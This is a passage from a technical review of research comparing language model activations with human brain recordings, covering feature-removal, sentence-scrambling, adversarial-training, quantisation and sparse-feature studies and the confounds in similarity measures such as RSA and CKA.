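*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, from May 2026, looked for the same relationship in multilingual BERT and did not find it. Dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12, while next-word error, measured here as the error in filling in a hidden word, fell towards the last layer. Neither pattern matched how brain scores varied across layers in English, French or Chinese. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

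| | Cheng and colleagues | Cross-lingual study |
|---|---|---|
| Models with dimension estimates | Six language and three speech models | Multilingual BERT |
| Context for each word | At least 256 tokens (language models) | The current sentence, 15 words on average |
| Text for estimating dimension | Random excerpts, last token only | Up to 8,000 tokens from the story |
| Estimator | GRIDE, with k chosen by inspection | Two nearest neighbours |
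| fMRI data per person | About 20 hours | About an hour and a half |
| Unit of prediction | About 90,000 voxels | 416 brain regions |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the cross-lingual study had little variation between layers to explain. Most pairs of BERT layers did not differ significantly in most regions, and the average English score at layer 12 was only about 0.014. The small amount of data per person probably contributed. The score fell to about 0.008 when the team replaced its standard blood-flow curve with several delayed copies of the activations, similar to the method Cheng and colleagues used. This drop is what one would expect if the regression had too many predictors for the data.

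Context may also matter, because a model that is given one sentence at a time can't build up a representation of the story, which may be part of what the middle layers contribute in the other study. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because OPT-125M also has 12 layers and shows a correlation of 0.90. The cross-lingual study did find larger differences between layers in Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model that processes text from left to right. Layers 1 and 14 differed significantly in 58 of the 416 regions. The study did not estimate dimension for Mistral, which would have been the closest comparison with Pythia-6.9B.

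The cross-lingual study suggests instead that brain scores depend largely on information that persists across layers, such as word meaning. This would explain why the scores change little from layer to layer and why FastText's static word vectors have a higher average score, about 0.020.

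## Tests of a single feature: removal, retraining and sparse features

Cheng and colleagues compared whole layers, each of which encodes many properties of a text at once. A layer's high or rising brain score alone therefore can't identify the feature responsible. To identify it, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the score changes. They have subtracted a feature from the activations, altered the input sentences, retrained or compressed the model, and replaced its activations with features that can be named. These studies all used finished models, so none shows when a feature emerges during training. They do test the assumption, in the third step of the proposed check, that a brain score changes when a single feature appears or disappears.

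### Subtracting a feature from the activations

In an early study of this kind, *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) used BERT and fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to one 8,267-word story. They labelled the sentences for six properties, such as whether the subject was singular or plural. For every property except sentence length, each word got the label of its sentence. They removed each property in four steps.

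1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts each of a layer's 768 activations from the label.
2. Subtract the prediction from the activations: h′ = h − tθ, where t is the label and θ holds the fitted weights.
3. Check that a probe can no longer read the label from h′.
4. Fit one encoding model on h and another on h′, and compare their brain scores.

Suppose one activation averages 0.6 in sentences with plural subjects and −0.6 in sentences with singular ones. The subtraction brings both averages to about zero without changing the differences between words within each group. Amnesic probing removes more, because it deletes the whole direction that a probe uses.

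The table gives probe accuracy averaged over BERT's 12 layers, with the chance levels that Oota and colleagues list.

| Property | Before removal (%) | After removal (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 72 | 45 | 43 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 77 | 42 | 50 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 79 | 46 | 54 |
| Tense | 88 | 46 | 66 |
| Subject number | 94 | 52 | 83 |
| Object number | 94 | 50 | 81 |

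The chance levels for number are presumably the share of the more common label, so before removal the probe for subject number was only 11 points more accurate than always guessing that label. Its accuracy could fall below that level after removal because the team had trained the probe on a different set of sentences.

Removing any one of the six properties significantly lowered the brain score in every layer, and GPT-2 gave similar results. Removing a random label made no significant difference, but that control is weaker than it looks because the team drew a new random value for each word. Each scan combines the responses to several words, so values that change with every word largely average out. Most of the real labels stay the same for a whole sentence and don't have this problem. Random labels drawn once per sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

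The subtraction also removes anything that correlates with the label, as Oota and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose subject number correlates at 0.3 with sentence length in the story, and a voxel responds only to length. Removing number then removes 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in length, so the voxel's score falls even though it doesn't respond to number. In the real data, subject and object number were hard to separate. The accuracy of the probe for subject number fell from 94% to 71% when the team removed object number, but only to about 87% when they removed any of the other properties.

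The most relevant analysis for checking probes compares, layer by layer, how much removing a property lowers probe performance with how much it lowers the brain score. Over the whole brain, the correlation between the two losses was 0.45 for the sequence of main phrases, 0.44 for tree depth, and between 0.22 and 0.26 for the other four properties. Subject number, the closest of the six to subject–verb agreement, was at 0.25. Oota and colleagues conclude that syntax has the most influence on the brain score across layers. But with 12 layers, a single correlation has to reach 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the six does. So even where removing a property lowers both probe performance and the brain score, the size of one loss is a poor guide to the size of the other.

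Much of the brain score also remained after the team removed all six properties. In 2024, Oota and other colleagues applied the same kind of removal to speech models.

### Altering the sentences instead

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* changed the text rather than the activations. It used brain responses from the Pereira experiments, in which ten people read 627 sentences. Kauf and colleagues fitted encoding models to predict these responses from GPT-2 XL's activations for the same sentences. They then tested whether activations for altered versions of held-out sentences could predict the responses to the originals.

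| What GPT-2 XL received | Brain score (r) |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only (such as "in", "to" and "that") | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
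| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing a sentence lowered the score by 24%, while removing its content words lowered it by 83%. An encoding model fitted on intact sentences might do badly on altered ones simply because they are unfamiliar, so Kauf and colleagues also fitted encoding models on altered sentences. This changed the overall level of the scores, but the pattern stayed much the same.

Part of this pattern has another possible explanation. The study used shuffled splits, on which an encoding model can do well just by identifying the passage, and it can do this from the nouns but not from the word order. The score for the original sentences also exceeded the estimated ceiling of 0.32. The result for another sentence from the same passage is consistent with this explanation, but each test set had so few sentences per passage that about 54% of the sentences in that condition had not changed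 places. Kauf and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger test sets, in which 17% stayed in place, and the main pattern held.

Later work by Feghhi and colleagues supports the conclusion with a different method. On contiguous splits of the same recordings, sentence structure added very little to the prediction once the regression included word meanings. The percentages in the table may not hold under a stricter split, but word meaning would probably still rank above word order.

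This doesn't contradict the BERT result, because a property can have a statistically significant effect on the brain score and still account for little of it. To be useful for dating a feature, the effect must be large enough to stand out from everything else that changes between two checkpoints.

### Training a model to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) made models worse at predicting brain responses and looked at which linguistic skills declined.

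They used BERT, GPT-2 small and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A small regression, the brain head, learns to predict voxels in language regions from the model's last layer. Training normally adjusts the layers below so that the head does better. Merlin and Toneva put a gradient reversal layer in between, which flips the sign of that adjustment. The head keeps trying to predict the voxels while the model learns to give it less to work with. At the same time the model continues to train on predicting words. The total loss is

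loss = 0.1 × (word-prediction loss) + 10 × (brain loss)

where the brain loss is −r², averaged over voxels. Squaring matters here. If the loss used r itself, the model could satisfy it by producing a strong negative correlation, which carries just as much information about the brain as a positive one.

The comparison model went through the same procedure with the brain images shuffled, so it had no real link between text and brain to unlearn. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if the brain score had dropped significantly and word prediction did not differ significantly. They then tested both models on more than 200 probing datasets and counted how often one scored significantly higher than the other.

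The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

| Model and recordings | Loss over all tasks | Areas with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Significant | Syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning, discourse |
| BERT, Moth | Significant | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Not quite significant (p = 0.055) | None |
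| GPT-2, Moth | No consistent difference | None |
| Llama, Harry Potter | Significant | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama, Moth | Significant | Syntax, morphology |

Performance on syntax fell in all four combinations with a clear overall effect, and performance on semantics fell in three. (The benchmark lists subject–verb agreement under both syntax and morphology.) Averaged over all six combinations, the overall loss was significant, but no single area's loss was. The exception, GPT-2 on the Moth stories, is at least consistent with the idea, because the training significantly lowered the brain score for only three participants.

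The comparison is too weak to support Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. With scrambled images, the brain head has nothing stable to learn, so the reversed adjustments push the comparison model in no consistent direction. They push the other model steadily away from whatever the head learns. That model may have lost more linguistic information simply because its activations changed more systematically. A stricter comparison would train the model to remove some other signal that its activations predict equally well, such as word length.

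They also trained models to predict brain responses better. These models outperformed the scrambled-image models in every combination, and outperformed the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that brain-response prediction and the competence tests rely on some of the same information in the model's activations. The competence tests are probes, so both measures are readouts of those activations, and training that makes brain responses harder to predict also tends to make syntax and semantics harder to decode. This overlap is necessary for using one measure to check the other, but the experiment can't identify which syntactic feature the voxels depended on.

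### Cases where probes and brain scores part

If a probe and a brain score share information, a model that loses a feature should do worse on both. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, where they ran probes and encoding models on the same compressed models.

The team compressed models mainly by quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. This damages a model slightly and unevenly, without any new training. They applied three quantisation methods (AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant) to models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The brain data came from nine people who listened to 11 Moth stories in a scanner. The team trained the encoding models on ten stories and used them to predict responses to the eleventh, a contiguous split. They measured linguistic skill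 with the same probing benchmark that Merlin and Toneva used.

Across all three families, models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain responses about as well as those with 14 billion, and models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. The quantization methods AWQ and SmoothQuant mostly preserved the brain score, while GPTQ tended to lower it a little.

The interesting cases are those in which the two measures disagree.

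| Comparison | Probe score | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, original and GPTQ | Bridging: 0.798 and 0.433 | 0.923 and 0.910 (not significant) |
| Qwen 1.5B, original and AWQ | Adjunct islands: 0.704 and 0.643 | 0.024 higher with AWQ (significant) |
| Qwen, 3B and 1.5B | Bridging: 0.798 and 0.789 | 0.923 and 0.850 (significant) |
| Llama, 3B and 1B | Object number: 0.720 and 0.713 | 0.929 and 0.830 (significant) |

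Bridging is the link between a phrase and something mentioned earlier, such as when "the door" belongs to a house in the previous sentence. Adjunct islands restrict which questions are grammatical.

In the first two rows, probe accuracy falls but the brain score doesn't. In the last two, the smaller model has a much lower brain score but nearly the same probe accuracy. Oota and colleagues report both kinds of disagreement and stress the first. The first kind is also the more serious problem for checking when features emerge, because if a model can lose a feature without lowering its brain score, it can presumably also gain the feature without raising the score.

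The short context used in the encoding analysis may partly explain the bridging result. The models were given at most 20 words of context, so the phrase that "the door" refers back to was often missing from the input. A model's ability to link the two could then add little to the brain score, even if the benchmark's own examples elicited that ability well.

Some of the reported numbers are also doubtful. The probe scores for Qwen 3B under GPTQ match those for Qwen 1.5B under SmoothQuant to three decimals in seven of the 14 tasks shown. Qwen 3B's three discourse scores under GPTQ, including the 0.433 for bridging, also appear unchanged in the column for Llama 3B under GPTQ. Two model families are very unlikely to produce the same three scores by chance, so a copying error seems likely. For Llama 8B, the paper reports infinite t values for some differences in brain score. This happens only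 if the difference is exactly the same in every participant, which is not expected from separate fMRI measurements. The p-values for Qwen fit six participants rather than the nine reported, since a t of 2.24 gives p = 0.08 with six participants and about 0.055 with nine.

The bridging result is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats it. The difference between small and larger models is better supported because it appears in all three families. It shows that a brain score can change for reasons that a given probe doesn't detect.

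### Predicting voxels from features with names

The designs so far test whether the brain score depends on a chosen feature. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, instead start with a voxel and use regression to select the features that predict its response.

Eight people had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and took the 2,304 activations at layer 12. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert these into about 32,000 features, few of which are active at once. They then averaged each feature over each sentence and added the sentence's average surprisal as another predictor.

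With 32,000 candidate features and 200 sentences, the regression has to be very selective. Lepori and colleagues used the LASSO, which minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Unlike the ridge penalty, this one sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving each voxel with a short list of features. The list averaged 18 features in the voxels the team first used to test the method. A second regression, with a ridge penalty, then predicts the voxel's response from those features and surprisal. The predictions were about as good as those from the 2,304 original activations.

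People can often tell what a sparse feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Feature 79, for example, responds to descriptions of places, and feature 40 to informal talk about emotions. In voxels that respond to abstract sentences, the regression selected feature 79 with a negative weight in 156 of 160 cases. This agrees with an earlier analysis, which had already shown that these voxels prefer abstract content. A different result would have counted against the method.

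In the voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, neither the sparse features nor the original activations significantly improved prediction over surprisal alone. The same was true of one frontal language region, the middle frontal gyrus. The sparse features clearly improved prediction in temporal language regions. In two further datasets, Lepori and colleagues again found the smallest gain in the middle frontal gyrus and the largest in the anterior temporal lobe.

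A model's surprisal values improve during training, and its activations can reflect how surprising a text is. This alone could raise the brain score in a frontal region, even if the model has not learned any particular grammatical feature. Adding the finished model's surprisal to the baseline at every checkpoint would account for this and keep the baseline constant.

### General and specific features

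The autoencoder that worked best, a Matryoshka autoencoder, arranges its features in five nested sets. The first set alone must roughly reproduce the activations, and each later set reduces the remaining error. Low-numbered features are therefore general, and high-numbered ones add finer detail.

The encoding models for the language network selected the first 128 features, which make up 0.4% of the total, far more often than their number would suggest. Lepori and colleagues conclude that voxels follow the broad dimensions along which a model's activations vary, rather than its fine distinctions. Some more specific features were also common across participants, such as number 389 (questions) and number 1,916 (statements about consequences). The encoding models for the language network used 828 different features. Many predicted only a minority of voxels, and a few were largely confined to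 one participant.

Feature 44, one of the two most popular features, is easy to misinterpret. It is active on the first token of every sentence, so its average over a sentence of n tokens is proportional to 1/n and reflects the number of tokens. All 200 sentences have the same number of words, but rare words tend to split into more tokens. The voxels may therefore respond to rare words, which the feature tracks only through the token count.

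The preference for general features could also arise because the experiment used only 200 sentences. If a feature is active in a share p of the sentences and raises a voxel's response by one standard deviation, its correlation with the response is √(p(1 − p)). This correlation is 0.5 for a feature active in half the sentences but only 0.14 for one active in 4 of the 200, and 0.14 is the smallest correlation that 200 sentences can distinguish from zero. Lepori and colleagues checked that the finer sets contain features that are active in these sentences, but those features could still be too rare for the regression to detect. They also point out that a voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, which would blur fine distinctions.

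Either way, a brain score from recordings like these, if used to date features, will mostly reflect broad ones such as scenery, people and emotions. None of the most widely shared features the researchers describe is a grammatical rule such as subject–verb agreement, though possessive pronouns come up in another group of voxels.

That group consists of voxels that respond reliably to language but fit neither the difficult–easy nor the abstract–concrete pattern. Ten features, mostly about people, predicted a cluster of them. The team then searched for the same profile outside the usual regions. In five participants, 143 of the 178 matching voxels lay in an area associated with thinking about other people's minds. The profile didn't appear clearly in the other three participants.

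### What each test would need at a series of checkpoints

Altering the sentences would be the simplest test to repeat during training. A researcher would run intact and scrambled sentences through each checkpoint and track the gap between their brain scores. An untrained model should show almost no gap if its score depends on sentence length and position, since scrambling changes neither. If a gap opens after a certain number of training tokens, that would suggest the activations have started to reflect word order in a way that helps predict brain responses. The researcher would have to fit a separate encoding model on the scrambled sentences, because they may be more unusual inputs for trained checkpoints than for early ones.

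Removal is nearly as cheap. The labels belong to the text and not to the model, so they are the same at every checkpoint:

loss at checkpoint c = R²(activations at c) − R²(activations at c without F)

If F emerges at t, the loss from removing F should rise at about t. It probably won't start at zero, because subject number correlates with properties that an untrained model already encodes. Removing length, position and word meaning before F would correct for this. Repeating the calculation with random labels, drawn once per sentence, would show how large a loss to expect by chance.

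Training models to predict brain responses poorly would take much more compute. Merlin and Toneva trained a separate pair of models for each participant and each of four held-out portions of the text. For eight participants, that makes 32 pairs, and repeating the procedure at ten checkpoints would require 320.

Sparse features are hard to compare across checkpoints because an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint has its own dictionary. The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues share one dictionary across checkpoints, so their features could be used as predictors in a direct test. For example, their feature for prepositions in Pythia-1B became important for agreement some time between 4 and 286 billion tokens. An encoding model could show whether this feature ever helps predict a voxel's response and, if so, whether it first does so in the same interval.

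## When high similarity does not mean shared features

Removing or altering one feature can show that a brain score depends on it, but most studies report only the score. Two systems can respond to different properties of a text and still score as similar, so a high score does not always mean that the model represents what the brain represents, although researchers often treat it as evidence that it does. Most research on this problem concerns vision, so it is less clear how serious the problem is for language.

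### Two systems that respond to different things

The problem is easiest to see with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between stimuli in two systems. Suppose a brain region responds only to the number of words in a sentence, and a language model encodes only the number of embedded clauses. A researcher compares the region and the model on two sets of four sentences.

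| Set | Sentence | Words | Embedded clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1. The dog slept all day | 5 | 0 |
| First | 2. The girl opened the red door | 6 | 0 |
| First | 3. The girl thinks that her brother knows who opened the red door | 12 | 2 |
| First | 4. The girl thinks that her brother knows who said that the dog slept all day | 15 | 3 |
| Second | 1. She knows that he left | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 2. The girl opened the red door | 6 | 0 |
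| Second | 3. On Monday morning the girl told her brother that the dog slept | 12 | 1 |
| Second | 4. On Monday morning the girl and her brother opened the red door of the house | 15 | 0 |

One system represents a sentence by its number of words and the other by its number of clauses, so the distance between two sentences is the difference between their counts. In both sets, the six pairs (1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4) differ by 1, 7, 10, 6, 9 and 3 words. In the first set, they differ by 0, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 1 clauses, and the RSA score is 0.99. In the second set, they differ by 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1 clauses, and the score for the same two systems is −0.45.

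In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the high score in the first set a "mimic effect" and the change between sets a "modulation effect".

A probe can have the same flaw. On sentences like those in the first set, a probe for embedded clauses could succeed by relying on sentence length. If the model began to encode length more clearly at some checkpoint, the probe's accuracy and the RSA score would both rise, and the brain data would seem to be evidence that the model had learned about clauses. Sentences in which the two properties vary independently would prevent this, but natural stories rarely provide them.

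### Networks that classify images by one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues showed that the mimic effect also occurs in large networks and real recordings, though only in vision. They trained one network to classify ordinary photographs and a second to classify the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and did little better than chance without it.

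The team placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. On images that contained the pixel, the two networks' RSA score was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not match the first network's distances.

The same trick worked with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Networks that relied on a small patch matched the RSA score of a network trained on normal images.

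In both experiments, the team had chosen the positions to fit the system it was comparing, and such a fit is unlikely to happen by accident. A further experiment, with human recordings, therefore used only the categories to position the pixels. For example, the pixels for animate things were close together, and those for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. These positions matched the score of a network trained on normal images, while random positions scored significantly lower.

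Language stimuli have a similar structure. Passages on related topics share vocabulary, style and often typical sentence length, so distances based on any one of these may resemble distances based on the others. Dujmović and colleagues object to inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score. They do not claim that confounds explain published results, since that would require finding the confound in each case, and they note that regression also has problems with confounds. They still recommend RSA for comparing recordings with distances that a specific hypothesis predicts.

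### Similarity scores for random text

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure that also fits no weights. It starts from similarities instead of distances. Let X be the table of model activations, with one row per sentence, and Y the table of brain responses. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the similarity of every sentence to every other, and to itself. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero,

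CKA = (sum of products of matching entries in K and L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used their random-token and untrained-model controls to compare CKA, RSA and regression. A useful measure should score random tokens much lower than real text. Regression separated the two most clearly, followed by RSA. CKA scored real and random text about the same, and scored the untrained models above the trained ones.

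Part of the explanation may be a known bias in the basic version of CKA. The similarity of a sentence to itself is always large, in the model and in the brain, so those entries match even if nothing else does. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows and with p and q columns, CKA comes out at roughly

√( p/(p + n) × q/(q + n) )

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can be high even for unrelated data. With 243 sentences, a table of 128 model activations and a table of 10,000 voxel responses have a CKA of 0.58 even if they have nothing in common. A corrected version, unbiased CKA, removes this inflation. It does not remove similarity that comes from real properties shared by random and normal text, such as sequence length.

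If a measure ranks untrained models above trained ones, its score can fall during training even as the model learns language. The photo-caption study that reported a moderate decline in Pythia's middle layers used CKA, so its analysis would be worth repeating with regression before looking for a cause of the decline inside the model.

### How often the right model wins

Regression separates real from random text because it can pick out the useful directions in the activations. But this flexibility also means that two different models may both fit the same data well once each has its own weights. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this problem in a case where they knew the right answer, using vision models and human judgements of photographs rather than brain recordings.

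In the original experiment, people saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan took 20 image models and fitted a table of weights W to each one's activations X, so that XW predicted 4.5 million of these judgements as well as possible. If S_bc is the similarity of photographs b and c after this reweighting, the model picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

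A higher T makes the choices more random. Avitan and Golan set T for each model so that its simulated choices varied as much as people's choices do. People agree with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time.

They then used one model to generate artificial judgements, fitted all 20 models to those judgements from scratch, and checked which one best predicted judgements about new photographs. They ran this test with 30 random samples for each model, giving 600 tests for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the model that generated the judgements 5% of the time. That model predicted best in less than 20% of tests with a few thousand judgements, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million.

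The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP, in particular, often scored highest on data that another model had generated. Giving every model the same number of features did not help. In an enlarged set of 30 models, even the easier task of identifying the type of training (on labelled images, without labels, or on images with captions) succeeded only 73.7% of the time with the most data.

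Avitan and Golan also varied how freely the models' activations could be reweighted, from leaving them unchanged to fitting a full table of weights that could mix every feature with every other. More freedom improved the predictions but made it harder to identify the right model. Models whose reweighted activations varied in many directions were also harder to identify. On the real human judgements, the most flexible method brought several models close to the noise ceiling, and no single model did best.

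An encoding model is also flexible, because it has a separate set of weights for each voxel. But Avitan and Golan warn that their percentages do not apply to brain data, where each response consists of many continuous measurements rather than one choice out of three.

The same approach could test whether a set of recordings can be used to check an emergence date. A researcher would create artificial voxels that respond to one feature, such as plural nouns, and add as much noise as real voxels have. An encoding model would then predict their responses from each checkpoint. If the score did not rise near the probe's date even for these voxels, a flat curve in the real data would not be evidence for or against that date.

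### Matching one region but not its relation to others

A score for one region also leaves out how that region relates to the rest of the brain. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used these relationships as an additional test for 47 vision models. Their fMRI data came from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips.

They first compared brains with each other, measuring how similar one person's responses in a region such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, were to another person's responses in each of 19 visual regions. The resulting list of scores is the region's alignment pattern. These patterns were stable across people and differed between regions. For six regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections, measured in 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict.

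For a model, the team computed the same list from one layer and correlated it with the brain's list. In an invented example, V1 has scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 with three regions, the first being V1 itself. Model A scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with the same regions, and model B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Both models match V1 equally well, at 0.5, but A's list correlates with V1's at 1, while B's correlates at −0.87 because B resembles the third region more than it resembles V1.

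In the real data, several quite different models tied for the best score in most regions. With regression, the top models predicted a person's responses about as well as or better than another person's brain did in almost every region. Höfling and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on RSA. No model's pattern matched the brains' patterns as well as those patterns matched each other, and models with tied scores often had very different patterns. The V-JEPA 2 family, which had the highest scores overall, matched the patterns of most regions poorly. Requiring both a top score and a top pattern match removed most candidates.

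This result comes from vision, but GPT-2 XL's near-perfect normalised scores on two language datasets raise a similar concern. A model's activations can contain enough information to predict responses in every brain region up to the ceiling, even if no layer is organised like any one region.

### Four gates for language models

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Xiao Jia applied a test of this kind to language, along with three others. Jia tested six small models: three versions of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two Qwen models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters. The brain recordings came from electrodes inside the brain (Brain Treebank), ECoG during a podcast (Podcast ECoG) and MEG (MEG-MASC). A comparison between a model and the brain counted as aligned only if it passed all four tests below.

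| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The activations predict held-out responses better than simple baselines and better than the best control |
| Relations | The pattern of scores across recording sites resembles the brain's own pattern more than the best control's pattern does |
| Removal | Taking a property such as surprisal out of the activations lowers prediction most for the responses linked to that property |
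| Reliability | The advantage over the controls reaches a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings |

The controls included random features of the same size, random features that vary as smoothly over time as the activations, time-shifted activations, and activations for shuffled words. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any gate, and Jia classified all of them as explained by controls.

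A test that nothing passes might be broken, so Jia added positive controls. An artificial signal planted in artificial brain data passed all four gates. In Brain Treebank, the pattern from one recording session matched the pattern from another, as expected. Word onsets and sound loudness were also detectable in some recordings.

### Whether there was an effect to explain

These positive controls leave out the most relevant case, a language feature that other studies have shown to predict brain responses. The raw scores suggest that the analysis did not reproduce the usual effect. Of the 414 prediction comparisons, 138 used an ordinary correlation, and only 35 of those correlations were above zero, compared with about half expected from pure noise.

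In the removal analysis, the intact activations have average scores of 0.021 in Brain Treebank, −0.014 in Podcast ECoG and −0.0001 in MEG-MASC. These scores are about zero, so there is no predictive accuracy for a control to explain. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, could compare ECoG scores across layers in what appear to be the same podcast recordings.

Jia lists results that would have counted as positive under looser rules. For example, the model's pattern correlated positively with the brain's in 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons, or 53%, which is close to chance. Most brain-prediction studies require more than a positive correlation.

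The comparison with controls is also biased against the real activations, which had to beat the best of up to eight controls. The best of eight noisy scores tends to be high by luck. If the activations and all eight controls were equally good, the activations would come first in one comparison in nine, or about 46 of the 414. They came first in only eight. The comparisons overlap heavily, so this shortfall could still be chance. But time-shifted activations were among the controls that most often scored highest, which could also mean that the real activations were misaligned in time with the recordings.

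The removal gate also gave strange results. Removing a property from the activations raised the average score in Brain Treebank from 0.021 to 0.055. In MEG-MASC, it lowered the average from about zero to −0.105, with nearly the same drop for all six properties (0.101 to 0.118). Because the MEG-MASC score started near zero, a loss of useful information can't explain the drop. Its similar size across properties looks more like the result of general damage.

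The positive controls were too easy to rule out these problems. The encoding model predicted the planted signal with a score of 0.987, whereas real language signals produce correlations many times smaller. For the relations gate, all the model comparisons came from MEG-MASC, but the brain-to-brain tests used the other two datasets. In Podcast ECoG, one person's brain failed this gate as a model of another's in all nine overall tests, so there was little reason to expect a language model to pass it there.

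The study is therefore weak evidence that controls explain the brain scores other researchers report. Jia limits the conclusion to these models and data, and acknowledges that strict controls can remove real language information. A more convincing test would first show that static word vectors predict the recordings, then check whether a language model improves on that prediction with the controls applied.

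### Models trained on proteins

Seven months earlier, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) had reported evidence for the opposite view. The study compared 16 models trained on text with three trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. The protein models are transformers, like the text models, and learned by filling in hidden amino acids, as BERT does with words. The brain data came from the 243-sentence Pereira experiment.

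The protein models reached at most 0.03 of the noise ceiling, and the weakest text model reached 0.23. Parra concludes that brain scores depend on exposure to human language, and that architecture and training task alone do not produce them.

The gap is large, but the protein models may have received badly damaged input. Their vocabulary is mainly single letters for amino acids, and Parra does not explain how they processed English words. If most words became the same "unknown" symbol, the activations would have contained almost no information about the sentence. A score of 0.03 under a ceiling of 0.32 corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.01, well below what untrained GPT-2 models reached in Parra's later experiments, though those used a different method. The later experiments compared training on English with training on computer code, and they are a fairer test because all the models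 could read the sentences. They did not show a significant gain from training on English over no training.

In the 2025 study, Parra also set the positional encodings to zero, which removed the models' explicit information about word order. Brain scores fell by up to 0.4, with the largest drops in models that read from left to right. Reducing the brain data to 50 dimensions did not change the main pattern, so the number of voxels doesn't explain it.

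Parra treats this as evidence that the scores depend on sentence structure. But a model trained with positional encodings has never processed text without them, so removing them may also disrupt how it represents word meaning. Removing them could also remove information about sentence length, which by itself predicts some of the Pereira responses. Parra describes five-fold splits without saying that they kept passages together, so part of the original score may come from identifying which passage a sentence belongs to. Parra's later models trained on scrambled English scored almost as well as those trained on normal English, which is also evidence against the sentence-structure explanation.

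Parra confirmed the effect of positional encodings with unbiased CKA and with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two sets of points. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is less informative than it seems, because it searches for the pairing of points that makes the two shapes match best. Suppose one system gives four sentences the values 5, 6, 12 and 15, and another gives the same sentences 12, 5, 15 and 6. Every sentence has a different value in the two systems, but the distance is zero because the same four values occur in both. RSA, which keeps each sentence paired with itself, gives a correlation of −0.53.

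## Whose brain, which region and which recording

Every brain score comes from particular people, one part of the brain and one recording method, and changing any of these can change when the score rises during training. Most of the evidence comes from fully trained models, so it shows how much the score depends on these choices but not how much they change when it rises.

### Six expert models and six brain regions

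Most studies score one model on several regions and report an average. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead made six versions of a model, specialised in sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They tested whether each version best predicted the part of the brain associated with its speciality.

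The team made these "experts" either by placing an instruction before the text, such as to focus on numbers, dates and quantities, or by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on text from the domain. They used three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested the experts on fMRI recordings from 62 people: three who had heard more than 90 stories, 49 who had heard *The Little Prince* in English, and ten readers from the Pereira experiments.

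For the story recordings, the team took its regions from Neurosynth, a database of which voxels published studies report as active when they mention a given term. Each region contained 5,000 voxels. The team then ranked the six experts in each region by how much better they predicted responses inside it than outside it. By chance, the matching expert would have an average rank of 3.5, so

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

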